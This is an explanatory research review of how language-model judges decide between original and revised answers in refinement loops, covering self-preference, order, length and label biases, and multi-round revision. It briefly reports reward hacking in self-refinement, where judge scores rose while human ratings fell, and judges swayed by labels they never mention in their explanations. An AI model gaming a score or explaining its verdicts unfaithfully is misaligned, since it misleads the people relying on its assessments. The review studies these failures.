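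If it is, a model with about 30 billion parameters now judges GPT-4o's answers to college-level questions far better than GPT-4o could. That judge is small but probably no longer weak, since the answers date from 2024 and the judges from 2026. Some of the newer models may also have been trained on the questions, because both the pairs and the exam questions behind them have been public for about two years. A fair test of weak judges today would need new pairs of answers from current models, which the JudgeBench method can produce for any question with a known answer. When Tan and colleagues made pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead of GPT-4o's, the gaps between the other judges they tested stayed similar, so the method doesn't seem to depend heavily on which model writes the answers.

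## Should the judge be a different model, and what biases its choice?

GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at choosing between two of Claude's answers, even though Claude was the stronger model overall. The choice of questions explains much of that result, but another cause may be that a model can repeat, when judging, the mistake it made when answering.

A little algebra shows how much shared mistakes can matter. Suppose a judge works out its own answer and picks whichever version matches it. On discordant pairs, let *c* be the chance that the judge's answer is correct and *m* the chance that it is the same wrong answer as the one in the pair. If the judge's answer matches neither version, it guesses. Its accuracy is then

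*c* + (1 − *c* − *m*)/2 = (1 + *c* − *m*)/2.

A judge that solves half of these questions and repeats the generator's mistake on 40% of them is right 55% of the time. A judge that also solves half but repeats the mistake on only 10% is right 70% of the time. So a different model can be a better judge without being a better solver, if it repeats fewer of the generator's mistakes.

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. They agree more often if they share a developer or base architecture, but also if both are accurate overall. A strong judge may therefore share more of a strong generator's mistakes than one would expect from another company's model.

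Adding judges helps less than one might expect, for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), so the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

### One generator and three reviewers

Tanveer tested reviewers from three model families on the same initial answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced these answers to 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Every problem had a numerical answer that a program could grade. The reviewers were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems on its own.

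Each reviewer read a solution without the answer key and either accepted it or rejected it with written criticism. After a rejection, the generator read the criticism and wrote one revision, which automatically became the final answer. The reviewer never compared the two versions.

| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
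| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Helpful changes | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Harmful changes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Rejected answers that the generator kept | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

The gain with gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant (*p* = 0.0005), because all 12 differences from the initial answers were improvements. The gain from self-review is not (*p* = 0.146), and neither is the six-point difference between the two (*p* = 0.238). Llama 3.1 8B accepted 98 of the 100 solutions and changed no final answers, but it still doubled the number of tokens used. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

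The clearest difference between the reviewers is that self-review rejected 17 right answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected none that self-review accepted (*p* = 0.000015). But self-review also caught more errors, so its balanced accuracy was about 75%, close to gpt-oss-20b's 77%. The two were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but self-review was much stricter. If the main problem with self-review were that it repeats the generator's mistakes, one would expect it to accept too many wrong answers rather than be stricter.

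### How the generator hid the reviewer's mistakes

Self-review rejected 18 right answers but led to only three harmful changes, because the generator kept the other 15 answers despite the criticism. The number of harmful changes therefore understates how often the review was wrong. In one of the three cases, the generator had correctly counted 17 circles. The review cited the nine-point circle, a theorem about triangles, to argue that there must be fewer, and the generator changed its answer to 7.

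The three right answers that the generator changed had to become wrong, because each problem has only one correct number. Tanveer stresses this result, but it is more informative to consider what would have happened if the generator had changed all 18 right answers that self-review rejected. With the same nine helpful changes, accuracy would have fallen to 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%. A low harm rate can therefore come from a generator that resists bad criticism, and the same reviewer could do much more damage when paired with a more compliant generator.

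Tanveer calls this resistance "revision inertia", but it was selective. The generator changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that self-review rejected (78%) and only 3 of the 18 right ones (17%). A generator that was reluctant to revise in general would have kept wrong answers as often as right ones. Either this generator could partly distinguish unfounded criticism from valid criticism, or the criticism was less convincing when there was no error to describe. In both cases, the revision step did part of the judge's job by keeping most of the right answers that self-review had rejected.

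### Was it the reviewer's family or its capability?

Tanveer's title credits the reviewer's capability, but the experiment can't separate capability from model family because each of the three reviewers comes from a different family. The paper calls gpt-oss-20b "mid-tier" without reporting how many of the problems it can solve, so that model may well be better at them than the generator.

The reviewers also seem to have done different amounts of work. Reviewing and revising took 2,844 extra tokens per problem with gpt-oss-20b and 1,539 with self-review, although gpt-oss-20b triggered fewer than half as many revisions. Each of its reviews must therefore have used at least 1,300 more tokens, presumably for reasoning. Longer reasoning could explain its better aim even if family made no difference. A cleaner test would compare two equally capable reviewers from different families, with the same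 token allowance. (Tanveer originally planned to study whether models that make different errors help one another, but found no level of difficulty at which all three made comparable numbers of errors.)

Missing reviews also complicate the comparison. The provider's rate limit cut off 16 of gpt-oss-20b's 100 reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances. This can only have lowered the share of errors caught, as the paper notes, and the number of right answers rejected, which it doesn't mention. If all 16 reviews were of right answers, the reviewer rejected one of the 36 right answers for which it gave a readable verdict, or about 3%, so the effect is probably small. But if the longest reviews were also the least certain, the limit may have prevented some wrong rejections.

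To save tokens, Tanveer also showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. They couldn't check the early steps of longer solutions, and some of the objections raised in self-review may have been to gaps left by the cut. The weak reviewer's results also depended on this change, because Llama 3.1 8B had returned mostly empty text when given the full prompt.

With gpt-oss-20b, adding a judge to compare the two versions could not have improved the result, because there were no harmful changes to undo. With self-review, a perfect judge would have undone three harmful changes and raised accuracy to 61%, but a judge that was right on fewer than nine of the 12 discordant pairs would have lowered accuracy.

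### Verifying answers from other families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares how 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families verify their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. The tasks include mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions.

The paper's main measure is "verifier gain", the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right and 16 wrong, so 77% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 17 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 6 points.

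Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers and largest when they verified answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems didn't gain more from verifying themselves. They accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own family than weaker solvers did, and slightly fewer from other families.

As with self-correction, this may be partly because some models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

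Another reason may be that verifiers favour reasoning that resembles their own. In 132 pairings of different models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. Across model families, the gain from verification also fell as similarity rose.

These comparisons don't quite answer which judge to use, because they change the generator as well as its relationship to the verifier. A strong model verifying its own answers faces a strong generator's mistakes, which are harder to spot, while many of the answers it verifies from other families come from weaker models. Part of the advantage of verifying across families would therefore appear even if the verifier had no preference for its own reasoning. Comparisons based on similarity could have the same problem, since two strong models may produce similar solutions because both are often right. Someone building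 a refinement system has one generator and needs to know which verifier works best on its answers. Tanveer's experiment has the right design for this but is far smaller.

### When a judge prefers its own answer

The experiments on self-preference are closer to refinement because the judge compares two answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, without telling them which model wrote which answer. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and programming, so the researchers could check which answer was right.

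A judge that prefers its own answer may be right to do so, so justified self-preference has to be separated from harmful self-preference. On the mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5 72B chose correctly 92% of the time on average. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Across the 11 judges, the rate of choosing their own wrong answer ranged from 30% to 86%, and it tended to be higher for better solvers.

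High accuracy can hide a complete failure to judge. Against Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 72B was right on 98.8% of these pairs, yet it chose its own answer every time that answer was wrong. A program that always kept Qwen's answer would have done at least as well. The same is true against four of the other six models. (The cases in which Qwen was wrong and a weaker model right are few, so these figures rest on small numbers.)

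Judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. On the mathematics problems, writing out its reasoning first cut Qwen2.5 7B's rate of choosing its own wrong answer from 57% to 19%, but Qwen2.5 32B's rate fell only from 71% to 56%. Reasoning first also means the judge must write an analysis for each comparison instead of a single token. Versions of these models trained to reason at length did better still, but they were judging their own, different answers, so that comparison is less direct.

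Even harmful self-preference may have little to do with who wrote the answer. A model that gets a question wrong because it finds it hard may also prefer other models' wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that removes the judge's own answer from the comparison. If the judge is just as likely to choose another model's wrong answer, its mistake isn't a preference for its own work.

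Studies that use scores have similar problems. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the scores that six models gave their own answers with the scores that other models gave the same answers. Qwen2 scored its own answers higher than the others did (7.64 against 6.58), but ChatGPT scored its own lower (5.21 against 5.72). For three of the other four, the difference was at most 0.12 points. *UDA* (2025) also reports differences in both directions, from models that underrate their own answers by 38% to models that overrate them by 90%.

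A judge that scores its own answers highly may be lenient with every model's answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) controls for this, using a task in which models choose between narratives so that writing style can't reveal which model made a selection. Most judges scored their own selections higher, but the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the selections' quality and each judge's severity. Telling a judge that a selection was its own or another model's did change its scores.

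### What if one model wrote both versions?

In refinement, the same model usually writes both the initial answer and the revision. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) argues that self-preference therefore favours neither answer. In that study, GPT-5.1 wrote and judged all the answers.

The argument works if the judge prefers whatever it wrote itself. But *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that apparent self-preference may be a preference for text the judge finds predictable. Two texts by one model needn't be equally predictable. For instance, if another model supplied the criticism, the revision may contain ideas the generator would seldom produce unprompted. A preference for predictable text would then favour the initial answer.

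ART's generator, by contrast, chose the initial answer less often than the Truster did, but the two chose among different sets of revisions, so the difference doesn't establish a bias in either direction.

A model that wrote both answers can also repeat its mistake when it judges them. If it still rates its wrong answer as correct, it will choose that answer even if it has no preference for any author or style. If a different model wrote the revision, as when GPT-5.4 mini reviewed Haiku 5.5's answers, ordinary self-preference matters again, and neither writer is an ideal judge.

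### Which version comes first

Some judges favour the answer in a particular position. If a program always shows the initial answer first, this becomes a bias for or against revisions. A judge that favours the second position accepts more helpful revisions, but also more harmful ones.

Ye and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in 439 pairs. Claude 3.5 changed its verdict in 17% of them and ChatGPT in 43%, with the other four judges in between. Some verdicts would have changed without the swap, since between 7% and 14% changed when the researchers sent the same prompt again.

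*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated the test on newer judges. After subtracting the changes that occur by chance, it found that swapping the two answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 in 100 for five language models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The bias remains in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight models tested were sensitive to order, and the worst changed an extra 24 verdicts in 100. Most of these models are language models with further training. The experiment doesn't show whether that training, the lack of a written explanation or something else causes the bias.

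Showing the two versions in random order adds no cost and stops the program from systematically favouring one version, but each verdict still depends partly on which order was drawn. Asking in both orders removes the bias but doubles the cost of judging. This would add about $7 per thousand comparisons for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most expensive 2026 judge in the test, and between 2 and 20 cents for a decision model. Averaging a decision model's probabilities from the two orders changed its accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. A judge like the Truster doesn't need to be asked in both orders, because it scores each answer separately.

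A judge that gives only verdicts can pick a different winner when it sees the two answers in the opposite order. Chen and colleagues call this a tie, which is fine for measuring a judge but doesn't tell a program which answer to keep. Keeping the original seems cautious, but whether it is the best choice depends on how often revisions help.

Suppose a judge picks the right answer in both orders for 70% of discordant pairs, picks the wrong one in both orders for 10%, and changes its pick when the order is reversed for the remaining 20%. The table applies these made-up rates to two of Zhang's cases and shows how many right answers each policy gains over always keeping the initial answer.

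| When the two verdicts conflict | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K (381 helpful, 44 harmful) | Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ (122 helpful, 159 harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the initial answer | +262 | +70 |
| Choose at random | +296 | +66 |
| Take the revision | +330 | +62 |
| No judge, always revise | +337 | −37 |

Conflicting verdicts are no reason to depart from the better fixed policy. Keeping the original answer when they conflict is therefore the best rule on BoolQ and the worst on GSM8K, where it discards 76 helpful changes to avoid about nine harmful ones. On GSM8K, the judge isn't accurate enough to beat always revising under any of these rules.

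### Length, tone and citations

A revised answer often differs from the first in more than its conclusion. It may also have more explanation, a friendlier tone or added references, and a judge may react to these instead of to the correction.

Ye and colleagues padded the worse of two answers to each of 500 questions without adding new content. Between 2% and 12% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. This test can detect only judges that reward padding, because a judge that penalizes it keeps choosing the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer. All five of the 2026 language models switched away from the padded answer often enough to count as biased, which meant at least 5 extra changes in 100 with statistical confidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding instead.

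*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that cheap judges strongly prefer longer answers, while the most advanced judges show no such preference. The two results are compatible if advanced judges penalize filler but not useful detail. An older or cheaper judge may therefore accept too many long-winded revisions, while a newer one may reject a correction because the generator surrounded it with filler.

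Other changes in style had larger effects. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. On a different set of questions, adding an invented citation to the better answer lowered accuracy from 66% to 41%, and adding one to the worse answer raised it to 81%. The 2026 language models were also biased against emotional answers and better answers with citations.

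Some of this may not be bias. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear, and distrusting an invented citation is reasonable. The tones were cheerful, sad, angry and fearful, so the test doesn't cover the apology that sometimes opens a revision.

Telling the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers isn't enough. The prompt in these experiments included that instruction, yet the biases remained. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* explains why a statistical correction can't rely on the verdicts alone either. If longer answers keep winning, either they are better or the judge likes length, and separating the two requires an assumption or some pairs whose correct answers are known.

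An easier precaution is to make the two answers look alike before the judge sees them. Chen and colleagues did this for models that reason at length by removing the long reasoning and showing only the solution after it. But a judge can't find an error in a step it doesn't see, so the shortened version must still include the full argument for the answer.

### Knowing which text is the revision

Refinement-aware bias is a change in a judge's assessment caused by knowing that an answer is a revision. Ye and colleagues tested for it on 500 questions, many of them open-ended. Each judge scored a revised answer twice, once alone and once with its history, including the original answer.

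| Judge | Revision alone | Revision with its history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |

According to the paper's discussion, judges consistently scored refined answers higher, but two of the six scores fell when the judge saw the history. All the changes are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them. The test also can't isolate the effect of knowing that an answer is a revision, because the history lets the judge compare the revision with the original, and the judge might with good reason raise its score for what improved.

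These scores are for single answers, and a small change in a score might not change which of two answers wins. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, described research on this bias as limited. Lukassen and colleagues left it out two years later, saying it concerns the judge's own answers, which a decision model doesn't write. But a program can tell any judge that one of two answers is a revision, whoever wrote it, so the bias could affect decision models too.

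The closest test with pairs of answers varied their stated dates. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) told judges that one text was written recently, in 2025, and the other long ago, in 1950. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. On the questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and 42% when it was dated 1950, a difference of 30 percentage points. The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 16 points. On the stories, the difference was 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

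The judges never mentioned the dates when they explained their choices, so reading their explanations would not have revealed the bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same pattern in later tests. But a label such as "revised answer" might have a smaller effect than a date, because a date of 1950 is a good reason to suspect that a factual answer is out of date.

Labels can also sway a judge when one model wrote both texts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had judges compare two summaries by the same language model, with labels that attributed one of them to an older kind of system. For five open models, the labels moved 29% to 51% of verdicts towards the summary with the more favourable label. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made the effect larger, up to 71% for Mistral. Reasoning before the verdict, which helped against self-preference, may therefore make a judge more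 vulnerable to labels.

The simplest remedy is to label the versions A and B, shuffle them, and leave out their history. This requires no extra calls to the judge. The program also has to remove phrases such as "on careful review" or "the earlier answer was wrong", or ask the generator to write its revision as a complete solution that doesn't refer to the first. The judge then doesn't see the criticism that led to the revision, which could help it find the disputed step. But criticism can also make a right answer look wrong, as it did with the 17 circles.

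## What happens with open-ended text and many rounds of revision?

A small language model, asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 300 words, wrote slightly too many. Its revision was about half as long, but it placed the temple Kinkaku-ji in Tokyo, whereas the first version had correctly placed it in Kyoto. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) presents this as a successful correction. A judge that checks only whether the post follows the instruction would accept the revision, but one that checks only facts would keep the first version.

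A revision of open-ended text can improve some aspects and worsen others, whereas a change to the answer to a question with one correct answer is helpful, harmful or neither. Which version of an open-ended text is better therefore depends on the criteria the judge receives and how it weighs them.

### Gaining support and losing meaning

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) measured two such criteria separately in *RARR*, which describes a system that looks for evidence about a finished passage and edits the claims that the evidence contradicts. A language model first writes questions that cover the passage's claims. A search engine finds web pages for each question, and the system keeps the most relevant snippet. As a gate, the model then checks whether the passage and the snippet imply the same answer to the question. If they don't, it edits the passage, changing as little as it can. A program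 then applies an acceptance rule that needs no judge, rejecting any edit of more than 50 characters or more than half the passage's length.

The first measure, attribution, is the share of sentences that human annotators found fully supported by the retrieved evidence. An editor could score 100% on it by replacing the passage with any of the retrieved documents, so Gao and colleagues also measured preservation. A revision scores zero for preservation if annotators judge that it doesn't fully keep the original intent. Otherwise, its score is one minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the original, with a minimum of zero.

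One passage stated that Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed India's 7th Central Pay Commission, and that the commission began in 2014 and reported in 2016. According to the evidence, it reported in November 2015. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and left the rest alone. EFEC, an older editor trained on Wikipedia passages, cut the passage to one sentence saying the commission was created in 2014. Both revisions got full marks for attribution, but EFEC's got zero for preservation.

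The averages show the same problem. Each group below has 150 passages, and both editors worked from the same evidence. The combined score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation. Gao and colleagues report it for the two editors, and the scores for unedited text are calculated here using the same formula, with preservation at 100%.

| Text | Version | Sentences supported | Intent fully kept | Combined score |
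|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | Unedited | 35.4% | 100% | 52.3 |
| | EFEC | 48.3% | 16.0% | 17.1 |
| | RARR | 43.4% | 90.0% | 57.0 |
| Chains of reasoning | Unedited | 24.5% | 100% | 39.4 |
| | EFEC | 51.7% | 6.0% | 7.1 |
| | RARR | 31.5% | 92.6% | 45.9 |
| Replies in conversation | Unedited | 13.2% | 100% | 23.3 |
| | EFEC | 48.7% | 39.7% | 31.9 |
| | RARR | 28.3% | 95.6% | 41.5 |

Going by these averages, a judge that scored only support would choose EFEC in all three groups, even for the chains of reasoning, where EFEC kept the intent of just 6% of passages. If it scored only preservation, it would always keep the original, because no revision can preserve a text better than leaving it unchanged. RARR has the highest combined score in all three groups, while EFEC scores lower than no editing in two of them.

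The comparison is somewhat unfair to EFEC, which, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, was not designed for this task. It was trained on single sentences, which probably explains why it shortens longer passages to one sentence. Weighting the two criteria equally is also a choice. In a conversation with many acceptable replies, it may be worth giving up more of the original for better support.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) concludes that an evaluation of revision should report both the newly supported claims and whether the supported content of the original survived. Measuring only the share of claims that are supported also rewards an editor for deleting whatever is hard to verify. But supporting every claim needn't conflict much with preserving the original. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until the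 evidence supported everything, they still preserved 88% of the original by their own measure.

Even two criteria can miss a fault. One passage argued that Homer Simpson has five fingers, so he needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion as it was. The edit improved attribution and changed little else, but the argument now contradicted itself. In another case, the evidence was a page promoting an old television series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. RARR wrongly changed the series' original network from NBC to MeTV.

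To check whether the edited texts still answered the questions, the researchers had a model extract an answer from each one. RARR's edits raised the accuracy of short factual answers by about 5%. On StrategyQA, the yes-or-no questions on which the Truster also failed to help, every editor they tested lowered accuracy, by up to 2.6%.

### A judge after every revision

Open-ended text can nearly always be changed again, so a program that revises it needs some way to stop. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that aims to improve the example answers used for training language models. A single model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, writes feedback on an answer, uses the feedback to revise it, and then judges the two versions on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If the new version wins, the next round starts from it; otherwise, the program keeps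 the old version and stops. The program runs for at most ten rounds and varies the order of the two answers to limit order bias.

Cayir and colleagues applied the loop to about 78,000 queries from TULU, a collection of instructions and answers for coding, reasoning and other tasks. Most queries went through only one or two revisions.

They also ran the loop without the judge, so that every revision replaced the one before, and had GPT-4 compare the results. With one or two rounds, the version with a judge won about 50% of the time. As the number of rounds grew, its win rate rose to as much as 72.5%.

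The 50% is expected, since the two procedures are identical until the judge first rejects a revision. The later rise is harder to interpret because the judged answer stops changing once the judge ends the loop, while the procedure without a judge keeps rewriting. The gap can therefore widen just from the unjudged text getting worse. There is some evidence that it does get worse. Without a judge, the fifth revision beat the second in only 33% of comparisons, and the ninth beat the sixth in 40%. In one example, a one-sentence description of summer became wordier with each round.

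With the judge, the fifth revision beat the second 81% of the time. However, a fifth revision exists only for queries on which the judge accepted five revisions in a row, so this figure covers the texts the judge favored most.

Cayir and colleagues also tested whether the judge would repeat its verdicts by showing it each pair ten times in random order. It again preferred the first revision to the initial answer every time, but its agreement with its earlier verdicts fell to 80% by the fourth revision. When it compared the last accepted version with the one it had rejected, agreement was close to 50%, so the decision to stop was almost random.

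That does no harm if the last two versions are equally good. But a judge can also waver because it misses a real difference, such as one version putting a temple in the wrong city. A judge that has a 50% chance of accepting each revision will accept one more, on average, before it stops.

### Checking one judge with another

Most of the evidence for *Refine-n-Judge* comes from asking a second model which text is better. GPT-4 preferred the loop's answers to answers written in one attempt on 85% to 89% of queries in three datasets. It wasn't favouring its own work, since it hadn't written either text. But if GPT-4 and Llama both favour thorough, neatly organised answers, a loop that uses Llama to select for those features will produce answers that GPT-4 also rates highly, whether or not they are better for readers. The two models' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, just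 as ten judges with correlated errors provide less evidence than ten independent judges.

One of the tests avoids this problem because its task, finding the acronym for a title, has answers that are either right or wrong. The loop got 81.2% right, compared with 74.8% for a single attempt and 62.4% for a simple rule that takes the first letter of each word. The improvement over a single attempt is real, but only 6.4 points. It can't be compared directly with the win rates, which come from other tasks and count preferences rather than correct answers, but it does show that readers can infer little about the size of an improvement from an 85% win rate.

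Another test started with answers that GPT-4 had deliberately padded, and the loop shortened them by 52% on average. So this judge doesn't simply reward length, at least when the padding is obvious and conciseness is one of its criteria. But shorter text can leave out something useful, and token counts don't detect that. The paper's other measures of quality all come from language models.

### How accepted errors accumulate

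A judge can help in one round and still do damage over several. Suppose every revision makes a text either one point better or one point worse. In this invented example, 60% of revisions are improvements in the first round. As fewer faults remain to fix, this share falls to 40% in the second round, 20% in the third and 10% from then on.

A biased judge accepts 90% of the revisions that improve the text but also 50% of those that make it worse, perhaps because those revisions add detail. A more discerning judge accepts 90% of the improvements and only 10% of the revisions that make the text worse. Either judge ends the loop the first time it rejects a revision. The table shows the average change in quality from the initial answer.

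| Maximum rounds | No judge | Biased judge | Discerning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.34 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.67 |
| 3 | −0.60 | +0.28 | +0.70 |
| 5 | −2.20 | +0.12 | +0.70 |
| 10 | −6.20 | +0.06 | +0.70 |

In the first round, the biased judge accepts improvements to 54% of the texts (0.6 × 0.9) and bad revisions to 20% (0.4 × 0.5), for a gain of 0.34. By the third round, 49% of the texts are still being revised. Of these, 18% get an improvement and 40% get worse, so average quality falls by 0.11. The judge's acceptance rates haven't changed, but it now receives far more bad revisions than good ones. This is the same break-even problem, except that the threshold changes from round to round.

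The biased judge's lead over no judge grows in every row, even though the texts it keeps have been getting worse since the second round. A rising win rate like the one Cayir and colleagues found can therefore occur even when texts are revised too many times. The example is crude, since real changes differ in size and a later revision may repair earlier damage.

A judge that compares only neighbouring versions could also accept five revisions that each drop a minor qualification, even though it would have rejected a single revision that dropped all five. Comparing the final text with the initial answer could catch this, but would require one more verdict.

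### When people or an answer key check the result

"Reward hacking" means that a system's score rises but the quality the score is supposed to measure does not. The term usually refers to training, but in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) looked for it in revision, where the model's parameters stay the same.

GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revised each of 23 college application essays written by people five times. A second copy of the same model gave comments and scores for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality. Every revision replaced the previous version. Human annotators with a background in the humanities then graded the essays by the same rubric. Three people graded each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.

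With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. An acceptance rule based on the judge's scores would have had little basis for going back to an earlier version. The human scores improved steadily only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, they stopped rising after one revision or fell in the last few revisions.

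Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without its history, was a much more reliable judge and gave scores similar to the human ones. The number of earlier rounds that the author and the judge saw also varied. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both saw the same number of rounds, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when one saw more than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. This is another reason to hide a revision's history from the judge.

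The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and people's scores rose over its later revisions. Both models are now old, and the experiment had only 23 starting essays, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is today.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) describes a more recent test that used tables, which have an answer key. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned pictures of tables into HTML, the code for web pages, and then revised each result seven times. The same model judged each version without the key and listed its errors for the next revision. Kim then measured every version's similarity to the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. The test used 476 tables from FinTabNet, which come from company reports, and 272 from OmniDocBench, which come from documents such as textbooks and newspapers.

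Average similarity on FinTabNet fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with 41.6% of tables getting worse and 23.9% better. On OmniDocBench it hardly changed because gains and losses cancelled out. The table shows the average change from the first version under several ways of choosing among the eight versions.

| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
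| Highest judge score, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Highest judge score, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Closest to the correct table | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Both datasets had versions better than the first. On FinTabNet, following the judge was worse than always keeping the first version, and on OmniDocBench it captured 20% to 28% of the possible gain. The rule for ties matters so much because the judge gave equal scores to between 37% and 49% of pairs of different outputs. Kim also tried stronger judges from other companies on smaller samples of FinTabNet, and they too did worse than keeping the first version.

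Requiring a revision to beat the current version by a minimum margin didn't solve the problem. No margin improved on the first version on both datasets, and on FinTabNet the only margins that avoided a loss were so large that they rejected every revision.

The judge's comments weren't the main cause of the damage. When Kim removed them and just asked for an improvement, the average loss on 99 FinTabNet tables was the same. An instruction to preserve the table's structure made severe losses less common, as RARR's limits on editing would suggest, but it didn't improve the tables on average. The results also hinted that this protection became unreliable when the prompt included the judge's comments.

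Tables differ from essays, and part of the loss may come from conventions in the answer key that a judge can't infer from a picture, such as how to record a column of currency symbols. Still, if a judge can't reliably pick the better of two tables with the original picture in front of it, high scores from a judge of essays are weak evidence that the essays have improved.

### When accepted revisions become training data

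Accepted revisions can also be used to fine-tune another model, which makes it more likely to produce similar text, whatever the judge's reasons for accepting them. If the judge accepted revisions because they sounded more confident, the new model learns to sound confident in its first answers. The judge's bias can then affect every answer instead of only the choice between two drafts, and there is no earlier draft to use instead.

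In the invented example above, almost half of the revisions that the biased judge accepted had made the text worse. A dataset built from the accepted revisions would label all of them as improvements. The last preference in a *Refine-n-Judge* chain would also be a poor training label, because the choice between the final two versions is close to random.

Cayir and colleagues avoided the second problem by training only on the final answer for each query. They fine-tuned two Llama models on the original TULU answers and separate copies of the same models on the revised ones, then had four language models compare the results.

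| Judge | Preferred the revised data, Llama 3.1 8B | Preferred the revised data, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| Claude | 62.1% | 70.9% |
| Gemini | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3% | 72.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for GPT-4, over 74%. All four judges preferred the models trained on revised answers, so the benefit doesn't depend on one judge's taste. But the highest win rates came from Llama 3.3 70B, which the paper names as its example of a reviser and judge. The new models may have learned some of its preferences, or Llama 3.3 70B may simply favour text that resembles its own. Scores on standard tests of chat quality also rose, but GPT-4 models did the grading there as well. Cayir and colleagues warn that the method could amplify a model's biases.

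Ramji and colleagues accept or reject revisions by comparing them with a reference, a good answer already in the dataset, rather than relying on a model's judgment. The model first writes its own answer to a prompt. Then, given the reference, it names a principle that would bring its answer closer, such as "conciseness and clarity". It revises its answer using the principle but without seeing the reference, so that it can't simply copy. The program keeps the revision only if it shares more of its wording with the reference than the first answer did. It then fine-tunes the model on the first answer, the principle and the revision, and repeats the process with new prompts.

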